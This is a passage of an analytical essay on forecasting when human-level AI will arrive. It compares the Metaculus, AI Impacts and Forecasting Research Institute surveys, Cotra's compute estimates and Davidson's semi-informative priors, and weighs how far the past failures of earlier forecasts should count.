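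People often quote the 2050 date without its condition, which was itself given an 80% chance. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional forecast (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so the machine is more likely than not to exist by about 2057. The question is also about what panelists will say. The institute had to correct its report on a related question after a reader complained, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would describe the AI of 2030 as closest to a "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance.

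Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when two easier milestones will be reached. The first is a program that can pass a college entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The second is one that can answer expert questions on any subject, pass a programming interview and assemble a LEGO set. Both programs must also pass a Turing test. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. These forecasts have been unstable. According to Alexander, the date for the first program began at 2055, moved to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, moved about fifteen years later for no clear reason, and then moved earlier again in 2022.

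| Forecasters | Made | Event | Median date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | 2026 | A program passes a set of tests of general ability | 2028 | 2 years |
| Metaculus, harder question | 2026 | The same with expert knowledge and LEGO | 2032 | 6 years |
| Survey that Epoch AI graded | About the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 | 5 years |
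| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 18 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2026 | Panel agrees on AGI for non-physical work, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 | 21 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | The same | 2050 | 24 years |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | 74 years |

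Three of the seven horizons are between 15 and 25 years, but the others range from two to 74, so the forecasts as a whole don't cluster around twenty. Different definitions explain only some of the spread. The third and fourth rows use the same definition and date from about the same time, but they differ by twelve years because one survey asked readers of an AI newsletter and the other asked published researchers.

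The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios, mainly forecasts an "automated coder". The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so good at programming that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. Such an AI might not match people at other kinds of work. The group's dates have moved in both directions. Between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an explosion in AI capabilities from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By August 2026, the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier.

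In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a forecast using a new version of Moravec's method. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a machine as capable as a person, whereas Moravec had estimated only what it would take to run one. She then worked out when somebody would be willing to pay for it. Alexander reports that her median date was 2052, and that two years later she changed it to 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her more than she expected.

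### Every task, but not every job

In the latest AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every job is 56 years later than the date for machines that can do every task, although machines that could do every task could do every job. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and the way the questions were asked may explain some of it.

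The gap is unlikely to reflect differences between respondents, because in 2016 Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions. The order of the questions is a likelier cause. Respondents reached the question about all occupations after a list of particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. The date when all jobs become automatable depends on the slowest one, and respondents expected their own job to take a very long time. The median wait for machines that could do AI research was 80 years among people who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 for North America. The question about tasks didn't prompt respondents to think about the hardest task.

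Many of the answers were probably improvised. Alexander notes that a researcher who works on computer vision or robot arms may never have thought about human-level machines in these terms, and that people without a settled opinion are easily swayed by wording. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave inconsistent answers, which supports him. They expected machines to be capable of every job in 104 years but of AI research, which is one of those jobs, only in 109. For machines that can do every task, the combined forecast was 30 years among people who had studied in Asia and 74 among those who had studied in North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference, so the dates don't seem to depend much on how experienced the forecaster is.

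Anyone who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 is therefore choosing between two answers to nearly the same question. The trend is more reliable than either date, because both dates have moved earlier in each survey since 2022.

### Counting the years of failure

Researchers have been trying to build a human-level machine since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. A forecaster can treat each year as an attempt and lower the estimated chance of success after each failure. In the simplest version, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*), where *p* is the chance the forecaster would have given the first year before any attempt.

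If *p* is 1/2, the chance is a half for the first year, a third for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. After the 70 years to 2026 it is 1/72 for the next year. The chance of another twenty failures in a row is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 71/91, or 78%, so the chance of success within twenty years is 22%. In general, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

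*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1).

With *p* = 1/2 this is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It is a poor starting point for AI because it implies that the people at Dartmouth should have been 91% sure of success within ten years. The table shows the results for other values of *p*.

| *p* | Even chance of success within | Chance in 1956 of success in twenty years | Chance in 2026 of success in twenty years |
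|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 95% | 22% |
| 1/21 | 20 years | 50% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 17% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The second row describes a moderate optimist of Simon's generation, who thought in 1956 that there was an even chance of success within twenty years. After seventy years of failure, that person should put the chance of success in the next twenty years at about 18%. Someone who starts at 1/300 learns almost nothing from the same seventy years, because they never expected success in that time. A long record of failure is therefore strong evidence against the optimists' original view, but it can't by itself justify a very low estimate today. Anyone with a very low estimate must have thought from the start that the task would take centuries, or have some other evidence.

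Davidson (2021) developed such rules for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much work had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost. To choose *p*, he considered how often scientists succeed when they try to build an ambitious technology, and how often a technology transforms work and society. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100. A value of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036.

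Davidson also counted attempts by growth in computing power and in the number of researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the first of these versions treats every 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as an attempt, so a year in which that power quadruples contains about 139 attempts. Both computing power and the number of researchers had been growing quickly, so these versions gave higher chances, 15% for computing power and 8% for researchers. After combining all three versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI can't be built, he arrived at 8%, and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

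A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method "useless", because research has no clear first attempt whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson has a fair answer to part of this: *p* can be derived from a judgement about how long such projects take, as the second column of the table shows, without estimating the first year directly. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his main model within a factor of two. But the judgement about how long such projects take is still subjective, and the result depends on it more than on anything else.

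The more serious weakness, which Davidson lists himself, is that the method leaves out any evidence about how close machines are to AGI. From the end of 2020 to 2026 the count of failures rose by six, so with *p* = 1/300 the estimated chance for the following year fell from 1/364 to 1/370. In the same six years machines began to write essays and programs and to pass for people in short conversations, and none of that enters the calculation. The omission can also make the estimate too high. Davidson thought it did so for the years just after 2021, because the best systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. Forecasters in 2026 have much more evidence than a count of years, which is a starting point for somebody who knows nothing else.

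### "They were wrong before"

The usual argument from the record is that researchers have been wrong many times about when human-level machines would arrive, so those who now expect them soon are probably wrong too. This argument has some merit. Minsky was "convinced" in 1967 and was wrong, so confidence is no guide to accuracy. Winston admitted that competition for funding had led researchers to exaggerate, and the companies that now predict human-level machines need far more money than his laboratory did.

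The founders of AI also thought they had evidence of rapid progress. So did Moravec, who measured computing power well but still got the dates for household robots wrong.

But "many times" is an exaggeration. Muehlhauser looked into this argument and concluded that the hype had peaked between 1956 and 1973. Most of the failures people remember come from one generation of researchers using one family of methods. Researchers in 2016 expected machines to take 45 years to match human ability, and researchers in 2022 were mostly too cautious about the milestones that can be graded.

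Forecasters today also have measurements that the founders lacked. In the 1960s nobody tracked how long a task a program could complete, or asked hundreds of people to predict the next year's scores and then checked their predictions. These measurements have limits. Epoch AI notes that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research, in which many people work at once on millions of lines of code. A steady trend in average scores also doesn't show when a particular ability will appear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), language models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, and researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. People can now check a forecast for next year against measured results soon after it is made, but they have no comparable check on a forecast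 for 2045.

The argument also draws the wrong conclusion from unreliable forecasters. A poor record is a reason to give their forecasts little weight and rely on other evidence. Suppose someone who hasn't heard any forecasts gives a 10% chance that a human-level machine will arrive within twenty years. If researchers would predict this whether or not it was true, their prediction should leave the estimate at 10%. If they would predict it 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, then 100 such situations would produce 9 correct predictions and 54 false alarms, and the estimate should rise to 9/63, or about 14%. It should fall only if researchers were more likely to predict success when the machine was far away than when it was near, which nobody has shown.

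Recent errors could support adjusting forecasts earlier instead of later. The date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier in all three repeats of the AI Impacts survey. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Three moves in the same direction may mean that researchers were slow to react, but they may also be luck, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

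Alexander warns against correcting forecasts in either direction. He has noticed that people who call forecasts unreliable tend to assume the error runs only one way. Some remember the hype and decide that human-level AI must be further away, while others remember ChatGPT and decide that it must be closer. The forecasters he knows have already tried to allow for both errors. He accepted a range of about 10 to 40 years from 2023, with room for error at either end. His advice is sound for anyone tempted to adjust a date by feel, but forecasters read the same news and see the same new models, so they could all be wrong in the same direction, as the researchers of 2022 were about ChatGPT.
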